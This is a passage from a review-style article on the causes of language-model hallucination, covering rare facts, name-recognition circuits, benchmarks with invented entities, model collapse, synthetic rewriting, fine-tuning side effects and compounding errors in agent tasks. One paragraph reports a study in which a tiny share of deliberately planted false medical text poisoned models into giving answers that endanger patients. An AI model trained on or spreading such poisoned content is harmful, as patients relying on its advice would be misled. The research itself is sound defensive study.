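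These experiments are very clean, which makes their results easier to interpret but less representative of real training. Real facts overlap, and junk on the web often resembles useful text. The largest model tested was also tiny by current standards. Still, the results suggest that the largest models don't fail on obscure researchers because they lack space. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold over 3 trillion bits. It seems more likely that they fail because these facts appear too rarely among all the other text. Larger models may also need fewer exposures to learn a fact, which would explain why size still helps.

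Badhe and colleagues describe how training puts rare facts at a disadvantage. A fact's average contribution to the weight updates is proportional to how often it appears, and later updates from common text can overwrite what the model learned. Rare names also tend to break into many tokens, which makes them harder to learn as units. Even if the model has stored a fact, the fact can still be missing from the output, since many systems discard the least likely tokens before picking one, and the correct token for an obscure fact may be among them.

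### How a fact takes hold

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how small models, with 44 million parameters, learned facts from similar fictional biographies. They tested the models throughout training on wordings the models had not seen, so that reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

The models first learned what biographies are like in general, including which cities and universities were common, but could not yet connect any of these to a particular person. At this stage they wrote plausible biographies and got nearly every detail wrong.

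Progress then plateaued for a period nearly proportional to the number of people in the data, which suggests that a person must appear several times before the model can learn that the details belong to that person. Accuracy on individual people began to rise only after the plateau.

The models did change internally during the plateau. A model uses attention, a mechanism that controls which earlier tokens influence the next prediction, to carry information from a name to the place where the answer goes. To test whether this ability was developing, Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at several stages of training and made a new model use them from the start. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

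When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the models got through the plateau sooner, apparently because the attention patterns they learned from the frequent people also worked for everyone else. But the models then took longer to learn about the rare people. The best mixture depended on the length of training, and changing the mixture during training gave the best results.

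The models also began to hallucinate about people outside the training data as soon as they acquired knowledge of the individuals in it. When completing an unknown person's biography, they had earlier spread their probability over the possible answers, but now they made overconfident predictions. In the terms of the statistical argument, they became miscalibrated about unknown people without making fewer errors about them. A base model that learns to link names to details evidently doesn't learn at the same time to stay uncertain when a name is new.

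### Recognising a name

Chat models do sometimes decline to answer, so post-training must add or strengthen some mechanism for this. Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for that mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model from features, internal signals that each respond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a famous name. They traced which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt, and checked their findings by changing the corresponding signals in the original model.

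They asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and then asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. The model answered "basketball" to the first question and declined to answer the second. The route from question to answer ran roughly as follows:

1. A question put to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, so refusal is the default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
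3. Other features, which connect Jordan with basketball, supply the answer.
4. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features instead, and the refusal stands.

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model said that he played chess. This suggests that these features help cause the answer rather than merely accompany it.

The second and third steps do not always happen together. In another test, the researchers asked for the title of a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and told the model to reply "Unknown" if it was not confident. The model named a famous paper on image recognition by other people. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model evidently could not retrieve one of his titles, so it produced the kind of title that would fit him.

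Li gives a similar example from a model's output. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that Hackergame, an annual computer security contest at a Chinese university, existed, but it made up the names of the challenges. The invented blood-test interval in the doctor's memo fits this pattern. The document counts of Kandpal and colleagues are also relevant here, because documents that mention a subject can make its name familiar to a model without teaching it the fact a user wants.

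*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for a recognition signal. The study used questions about films, cities, songs and basketball players to test Google's open Gemma 2 models. It found patterns of internal activity, called directions, that distinguished subjects the model could describe from those it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made a chat model refuse questions about subjects it could describe, while strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

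The directions that signal whether a subject is familiar were present in the base model, before any training to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to use this signal when deciding whether to refuse. The signal also affected whether later parts of the model could retrieve a subject's attributes, so it probably played some role in recall before post-training.

Neither study shows that this mechanism explains most hallucinations. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both studies used short questions about a single named subject, and nobody has shown that the same circuit controls claims late in a long report.

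### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A better signal of what a model knows would respond to the specific fact and not just the name. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models without outside tools have become more accurate on short factual questions mostly because they store more facts, and to a lesser extent because they are better at telling what they know from what they don't. The Hackergame example fits this view. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew more about the contest and could list nineteen real challenges, but that is little evidence of how it would handle another obscure contest.

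A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. That requires discrimination, which researchers often measure with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

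Yona and colleagues report that published scores for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has a score of 0.71. The model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5% by abstaining. With a score of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. The exact share depends on how the simulation distributes confidence, but losing so many correct answers gives developers an obvious reason to let a model answer.

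They also conjecture that models may never be able to separate truths from errors perfectly. This is harder to support with current scores, which only cover the methods people have tried. If thinking can recover a fact that a direct answer misses, a model may be able to produce a better confidence signal than its first one.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Asking a model about an invented subject is a simple way to test whether it can decline to answer, because any description of the subject must be false. Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 such subjects in *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real terms and names. Examples include "levamisole dermatitis", "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The researchers discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, though a few of the rest may still exist.

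They then asked models whether each subject existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Another model judged whether each response abstained. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that did not. For four models on the invented terms, the rates were:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
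| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted nonexistent terms as real in only 3% of cases, but defined them in 35% of cases when the question assumed they existed. A model can apparently detect that a term is strange and still go along with the user's wording. The question "What does it mean?" also allows a plausible answer built from familiar parts, whereas a question about a date requires something more specific.

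Larger models did not reliably define fewer invented terms. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters defined 51% of them, almost twice the rate of the 8-billion version in the table. In the Qwen 3 family, rates generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Larger models may match more of a recombined name to familiar terms, but Jung and Gonen did not look inside the models to test this. Some of the models with the lowest rates also refused more often when asked about common, real subjects, so they did not always distinguish real terms from invented ones reliably. The newest closed models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

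The rates also leave out some errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had correctly abstained and found that 11 of them contained false claims about related subjects. For example, a model can decline to define an invented disease but then misdescribe a real one it offers as an alternative.

Researchers tested whether invented subjects can stand in for rare ones by repeating the questions with real subjects that appeared no more than 15 times in the corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of subject, abstention rates for invented and rare subjects had a correlation of 0.755, compared with 0.322 for invented subjects and common ones (those that appeared at least 500 times). A model that tends to answer questions about invented subjects will probably also answer questions about rare ones.

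This match is useful, but it covers only how often a model answers, not how often it is right. Abstaining is always correct for an invented term, since any answer would be an error, but a model may have stored the right answer about a rare disease and would withhold it by abstaining. The two rates can also be correlated without being equal.

Fan and colleagues found in *HalluHard* that models err more on obscure real items than on invented ones, as one would expect from the recognition circuit. A completely unfamiliar name leaves the refusal in place, but a name the model has seen a few times may suppress it even if the model knows no facts about that name. A model that passes a test on invented diseases could therefore still make up details about a rare real one.

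## False training data, and what added data can repair

How well a model learns a claim depends on how often the corpus repeats it, so models learn rare facts badly and popular misconceptions well.

### Misconceptions that models repeat

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. The researchers call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer that the training text makes likely.

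GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. That error has a different cause, because nothing in the corpus favours 14812. A model that learned its corpus more thoroughly should get better at multiplication but worse at answering the question about knuckles.

The results seemed to support this. Within a family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The 58% includes uninformative answers, since "No comment" counts as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of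 the person's.

The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions inflates the error rate, though. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. That left 437, and they used what they had learned to write the other 380. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

Larger models may do worse on TruthfulQA because they repeat what people write, or merely because the wording of its questions confuses them. When one to three words in each question were changed to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the results. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used to select the questions, also got worse with size. These results make a good case that the models were repeating what people write.

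The trend with size turned out to matter less than post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base GPT-4 model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but post-training raised its score considerably. One plausible reason is that the web contains many pages debunking the knuckle myth. If a model has learned both the myth and the correction, post-training only has to make it favour the correction.

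TruthfulQA is now of little use for comparing new models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so they may be in the training data. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that simple rules were enough to find the right option in 79.6% of the benchmark's multiple-choice items without the question text. The benchmark's creators responded with a new multiple-choice version.

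### Small amounts of false text

On an obscure subject, the training data may contain no correction that post-training could teach the model to favour. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber, Yang and colleagues suggests that a little false text can do harm in that case. The researchers added false medical information to a popular training dataset to simulate deliberate tampering. Even a small amount could produce models that endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency resource AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, puts the amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data.

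False text that makes up one part in 100,000 of a corpus can matter because a model's answer about a disease depends mostly on the text about that disease, which may itself be a tiny part of the corpus. The study concerned falsehoods that somebody had concentrated on chosen topics, so it doesn't measure how much harm the web's ordinary, scattered errors do.

### Training on model-written text

Models themselves are a more routine source of false text. If a model invents a clinical trial and somebody publishes that text, the trial may enter the next training corpus as though it had taken place.

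*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader effect of such recycling, called model collapse, in which each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about whatever was rare in the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and barely resembles that data.

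Rare content goes first because of the way sampling works. Suppose that one sentence in a corpus of 1,000 gives an obscure person's birthday. A perfect model would learn that this sentence makes up a thousandth of the text. If it then writes 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from, the chance that none of them gives the birthday is

(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once the birthday has dropped out, no later generation can recover it from its training text. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, if this goes on long enough, even models that learn perfectly end up with a corpus that repeats a single item. Real models also make mistakes in learning, which can add falsehoods as well as remove facts.

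Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had the model generate a replacement for the whole dataset, trained another copy on the replacement, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about revival architecture. Given the same passage, the ninth-generation model listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits.

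The paper with the famous jackrabbit example also reports that performance fell only slightly when each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original articles. The method of generating text may have sped up the collapse, because the software searched for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random, which would tend to remove rare content faster.

### Keeping the original data

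Developers normally keep their old training data when they collect more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared replacing old data with adding to it. Both procedures began with a collection of children's stories and trained a new model from scratch each round, using models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Each model then wrote another collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous collection or was added to all the earlier ones.

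Replacing the stories made the models steadily worse at predicting the original kind of text, but accumulating them did not, and sometimes improved the models slightly. Part of this advantage could have come from the extra text, so the researchers also replaced the old stories with a purely synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they could calculate the error exactly. Let T be the number of examples in each round, d the number of input variables and σ² the variance of the noise in the examples. With c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), the expected error of the nth model is

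replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c × π²/6

When data accumulate, the examples from round i make up only 1/i of the data at that point. Their noise shifts the fitted model by an amount proportional to 1/i, and the squared error by 1/i². The sum of those terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With a purely synthetic dataset that grows each round, the terms are roughly 1/i, whose sum has no limit. Compared with the first model's error, this gives:

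| Models trained in sequence | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset (approximate) | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This is strong evidence against the prediction that models must eventually become useless, but weaker evidence about rare facts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, and nobody tested whether the models trained on them remembered specific details. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

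Keeping the original text doesn't stop its share of the corpus from shrinking. By the eighth round it is down to an eighth, the same as the share of useful text in Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment. Model-written stories aren't junk, so they might do much less harm, but a rare fact would still be diluted by a growing amount of other text.

According to *Context Collapse* (2026), *Strong model collapse* proves a seemingly more alarming theoretical result, that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. The conflict with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is largely one of definition. They ask whether error grows without limit over many generations, while the theorem concerns whether more data keep reducing it, and a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

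Newer experiments also suggest that the mixture of training data matters more than whether it includes synthetic text. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) followed chains of GPT-2 models through seven generations, using training data that ranged from 0% to 100% synthetic. The damage nearly levelled off in models trained on mixed data but kept growing in those trained only on synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a single round of large-scale training on synthetic text does not necessarily hurt, and that the right kind and proportion could help considerably, although training on textbook-style synthetic data did produce some of the patterns of collapse.

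### How much of the web machines write

Synthetic text is already hard to avoid when collecting a corpus in 2026. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

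*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure, 10% of English pages in July 2026. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector. Language can't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues find more machine-written text in English than in other languages. The figures probably differ because Visokay and colleagues corrected for pages the detector misses, while Bestvater and colleagues counted only the pages it flagged.

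Machine-written text is more common on newer pages. In a Pew Research Center study, more than a third of English pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of machine authorship. However, Pew notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that they aren't a random subset. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the company Graphite in which the machine-written share of new articles has stayed at around half since early 2025. The share of the whole web can still rise as new pages join older ones that people wrote.

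Machine-written text can be accurate. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found no statistically significant evidence that the spread of such text had made the web less accurate. This is reassuring about claims a researcher can readily check, but less so about obscure claims, which are harder to check and on which models make most of their errors.

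The distribution is more worrying than the total. Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected. The latter include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and Zurich's city council. Such sites are also where one would expect to find facts that appear nowhere else. If a model writes the history page for a small club's website and gets the founding year wrong, the corpus may contain no other page with the correct year.

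These are shares of the web, and developers filter what they collect, so the share in a finished corpus may be quite different. Filtering out everything that looks machine-written could remove correct pages, because a local organisation may have used a model only to tidy up the text.

### Why one wording is not enough

Even true text can leave a model unable to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li studied this in an earlier part of their series, *Knowledge Storage and Extraction* (2023), again with invented people. They trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 people until it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, where it got only 9.7% of the answers right.

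The model had stored the facts, since it could recite them, but it failed because of the cues it used to recall them. Suppose a biography always gives a woman's birthplace, then her university, then her employer. The model can learn to predict the employer from her name, birthplace and university together. A question about where she works supplies only her name, and the model may never have learned to predict the employer from the name alone.

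The researchers then gave the model five versions of each biography, with different wordings and the sentences in different orders. Accuracy on the untrained half rose to 96.6%. Any fact might directly follow the name in the varied texts, so the name became the only dependable cue. Tests of the model's internal activity supported this explanation. A person's attributes were already detectable at the name after varied training, whereas after training on one version they often became detectable only just before the attribute itself.

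Accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8% when the training data included many versions of other people's biographies. The model seems to have learned from the well-documented people how to store facts about the rest, much as the frequent names in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments sped up learning about everyone. The benefit may be smaller for web data, because real biographies don't share a template.

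Copying a page a hundred times makes its facts appear more often in the training data, but may teach the model only to recite the page. This may partly explain why the models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* failed to recall facts they had stored, although that study didn't control how often, or in how many wordings, a fact had appeared.

### Rewriting as a source of data

A company that wants a model to learn its manuals has exactly this problem, because each manual exists in one version. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, use another model to supply the variety. Their method, called EntiGraph, works as follows:

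1. A model reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. For many pairs and triples of these entities, the model writes a new text on how they are related according to the document.
3. The developers continue pretraining a base model on the new texts, with some general text mixed in so that it doesn't forget other things.

They began with 265 articles and books totaling 1.3 million tokens. From these, GPT-4 Turbo generated 455 million tokens, about 350 for each original one. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the generated text, then gave it multiple-choice questions about the original documents, which it could not consult while answering. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

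Training on the original documents alone gave no improvement, and plain paraphrasing gave much less than EntiGraph. At least some of EntiGraph's gain must have come from the documents rather than from GPT-4's prior knowledge of these books, because GPT-4 scored only 51.3% when it answered without the documents.

Researchers at Meta and their collaborators let the model choose how to study, in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025). The model first proposes strategies that suit a document, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself or connecting it to other knowledge. It then applies each strategy to produce training text. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained in this way gave the following results:

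| Test | Accuracy after active reading | Gain over ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents | Implied accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from SimpleQA with answers in Wikipedia | 66% | 313% | about 16% |
| FinanceBench, on company reports | 26% | 160% | 10% |

The team also applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model did better on factual questions than some models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Li, by contrast, found that models of a given size had hardly improved on obscure facts over the years. Both results can be true if small models can hold more facts than they learn in ordinary training, as the capacity experiments suggested.

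In the experiments behind the table, the researchers chose source documents that contained the answers, but a developer seldom knows in advance which page a user's question will depend on. The 26% score on company reports is still poor for anyone who wants to rely on the figures.

Rewriting might also inflate scores by introducing test questions into the training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) checked a different set of rewritten web texts for sequences of ten tokens shared with its benchmarks. In the worst case, it flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%. Copied test questions are therefore unlikely to explain the gains in that study, but a search for identical sequences would miss reworded questions.

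### Fine-tuning on new facts

Developers have a cheaper option, which is to fine-tune a finished model on questions and answers containing the new facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested its side effects in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

They first had to determine which facts the model, Google's PaLM 2-M, could already produce. They prompted it with each question using ten different sets of worked examples, and collected both its most probable answer and others sampled at random. If none of the answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the remaining facts into three classes by how reliably the model produced them.

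The team then built fine-tuning sets with different proportions of unknown facts. The sets were all the same size, so a higher proportion of unknown facts did not also mean more training. The team trained a copy of the model on each set and tested it on questions outside the training set.

The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when it had learned few of them, they did little harm. As it learned more of them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. In the study's linear fit, learning a training set of only unknown facts would lower accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and learning one of only known facts would raise it by about 7.

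The damage also extended to other kinds of questions. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could increase errors about who founded a company. This fits the idea that a model trained on answers its weights don't support learns a habit of giving unsupported answers, as well as the facts themselves. Some of the errors could also come from overwriting, in which updates for a new fact disturb old ones. The experiment can't fully separate these two explanations.

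The label "unknown" is also slightly uncertain. A fact that the model never produced in these trials might still have been stored in its weights, as later work on stored but unrecalled facts suggests. If some of the supposedly new facts were already there, truly new ones may have a larger effect than the experiment shows.

Two later studies found similar effects. In the study described earlier, Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning their small models on new people quickly damaged what the models had learned about the old ones. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Mixing known facts with new ones gave the best results, but accuracy on questions outside the training data still fell. The model also became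 more confident and rarely declined to answer.

Stopping early and including familiar facts both limit the damage, but stopping early also leaves many of the new facts unlearned. None of this shows that a finished model can't safely learn anything. EntiGraph and active reading train on a large body of varied text, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used short questions and answers, which gave each new fact very little context. The practical lesson is that a few thousand question-and-answer pairs are a poor way to add knowledge, though they may work well for teaching a format or a tone. (Training a model to abstain when it lacks the fact is a separate use of fine-tuning.)

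### What each method improves

Coverage, repetition and correctness need different repairs:

| Method | Coverage | Repetition | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep original text beside synthetic text | Preserves it | Rare facts still become a smaller share | No direct effect |
| Rewrite documents already in the corpus | No gain | Improves it, with varied wording | No gain |
| Apply EntiGraph or active reading to new documents | Improves it for those documents | Improves it | Depends on the documents and the rewriting model |
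| Fine-tune on new questions and answers | Improves it slowly | Little gain | Can increase errors on other facts |
| Remove or correct false text | No gain; careless removal reduces it | Reduces repetition of the falsehood | Improves it |

Rewriting thus mainly helps with facts that are correct but scarce. It copies mistakes in the source as readily as facts. If a hospital's guideline contains a misprinted dose, EntiGraph could repeat the misprint in hundreds of reworded passages, and the model would learn it thoroughly. The rewriting model can also add its own errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might invent relations between the entities in a document. The risk is presumably greatest with specialised documents, which most need rewriting.

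Rewriting existing text cannot add knowledge that nobody has written down. Badhe and colleagues include diagnostic workflows and technical crafts in the long tail because practitioners document little of them. A hundred rewritten versions of a surgical manual would not teach a model a technique that surgeons only show each other in the operating theatre. Somebody would first have to interview or film the surgeons to create the training data.

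Added data also go out of date, and thorough rewriting could make this harder to fix. In the example of the doctor's memo, if developers had rewritten the old edition of the guideline several hundred times, the model would have learned the outdated 20 mg dose in many different wordings, and a single copy of the new edition would be unlikely to displace it. The developers would have to remove the old passages from the next training run and rewrite the new edition just as thoroughly, and do so again whenever the guideline changed.

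## How errors arise and grow in multi-step tasks

Better training data makes a model less likely to get a given fact wrong. But a long task can involve hundreds of facts, inferences and actions, and one mistake may spoil the result.

### Small risks multiplied

The simplest way to estimate the danger assumes that a task has n steps, that a system gets each one right with probability p whatever happened in the others, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a target success rate s gives the longest task the system can complete at that rate:

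n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability of each step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from similar assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but stress that raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps.

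None of the assumptions holds exactly. Some errors are harmless, such as an author's misspelled name in a memo whose advice is sound. Errors also cluster. A model that has learned little about a disease will probably get several claims about it wrong in the same memo, so more memos will be free of errors than the formula predicts.

The assumption that matters most is that nothing ever gets corrected. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, analyse a version with recovery. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong when everything before it is right, and c the chance that a step puts an earlier mistake right. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps is

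sₙ = (1 − ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1 − sₙ₋₁)

and it settles at c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With ε = 1%, this gives:

| Chance of recovery at each step | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Dziri and colleagues still expect long tasks to fail, because they take c to be the chance of returning to the right answer by accident, which is usually far smaller than ε. This estimate seems too pessimistic for a system that writes a program, runs it and reads the error messages. It may be about right for hallucinated facts. If a memo cites a clinical trial that never took place, no error message appears, so the false citation can remain in the finished memo.

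### How long a task a model can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Agents are systems in which a model takes actions, such as running code, over many steps. METR timed human experts on software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and estimated each agent's 50% horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes. The horizon reflects failures of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many began with a hallucination.

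Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Its 50% horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted ratio, given the noise in the data.

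Claude Opus 4.5 was much further off. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original task suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Someone who saw only the 50% figure would not expect the model to fail one in five tasks of about half an hour.

METR has since revised its task suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, with results mostly inside the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts the 50% and 80% horizons together. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reanalyzes the underlying runs, and its results let us calculate the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon for more models. On the original suite, Zhao's fitted curves imply ratios of about 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for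 GPT-5, so a constant risk would describe these two models quite well. On the revised suite, nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had ratios of 0.25 or less.

### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

One explanation for a wide gap is that agents fail early or not at all. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive:

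S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The parameter λ sets the timescale, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, and the leading ones fell between 0.6 and 0.9. People had a k of about 0.37. Better models had longer timescales but no consistently lower k.

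Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis because of these results in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Falling risk doesn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.5's results, though. On a Weibull curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322 raised to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6 the ratio is 0.15, and a ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected the model's k to be closer to the human value, and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for it was similar to those for other models.

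It is also unclear which curve fits the data better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was the better fit for seven models and METR's own curve for the other seven. Ord notes that the two curves differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. METR's data therefore give little guidance for work that needs that much reliability.

A wide gap can also appear when the risk is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.01%. An agent would succeed on 80% of 10-minute tasks and 50% of 92-minute tasks, so the ratio of the two lengths would be 0.11. The pooled risk seems to fall with length only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that no single-run curve of METR's kind can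 rule out a risk that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. In the example, an agent would succeed in both of two attempts at a 10-minute task 68% of the time, exactly as often as in one attempt at a 20-minute task. This equality holds whenever the risk within each task is constant, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. With a falling risk, requiring a second success would cost more than doubling the length does; with a rising risk, it would cost less. Zhao's general formula, for tasks that share the same k, is

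P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk across several hundred variants of this analysis. For the five models with the longest horizons on METR's original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. Zhao cites a related study by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring four successes in four attempts shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant risk would have shortened it by a factor of 4.

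This is enough to cast doubt on the claim that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, but not to show that the risk rises. On the revised suite, the sign of rising risk disappeared when Zhao excluded tasks for which METR had estimated human completion times rather than measured them. METR also never ran the same task at two lengths, so an apparent rise may only mean that long tasks are harder per minute for an agent. The preprint has one author, who reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding.

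So the horizon ratio of Claude Opus 4.5 most likely reflects, at least in part, large differences between tasks that take people the same time. These differences could come from the training data if some tasks use familiar tools and others require facts or methods that few people have written about. METR's data don't test that explanation.

### Defending a wrong answer

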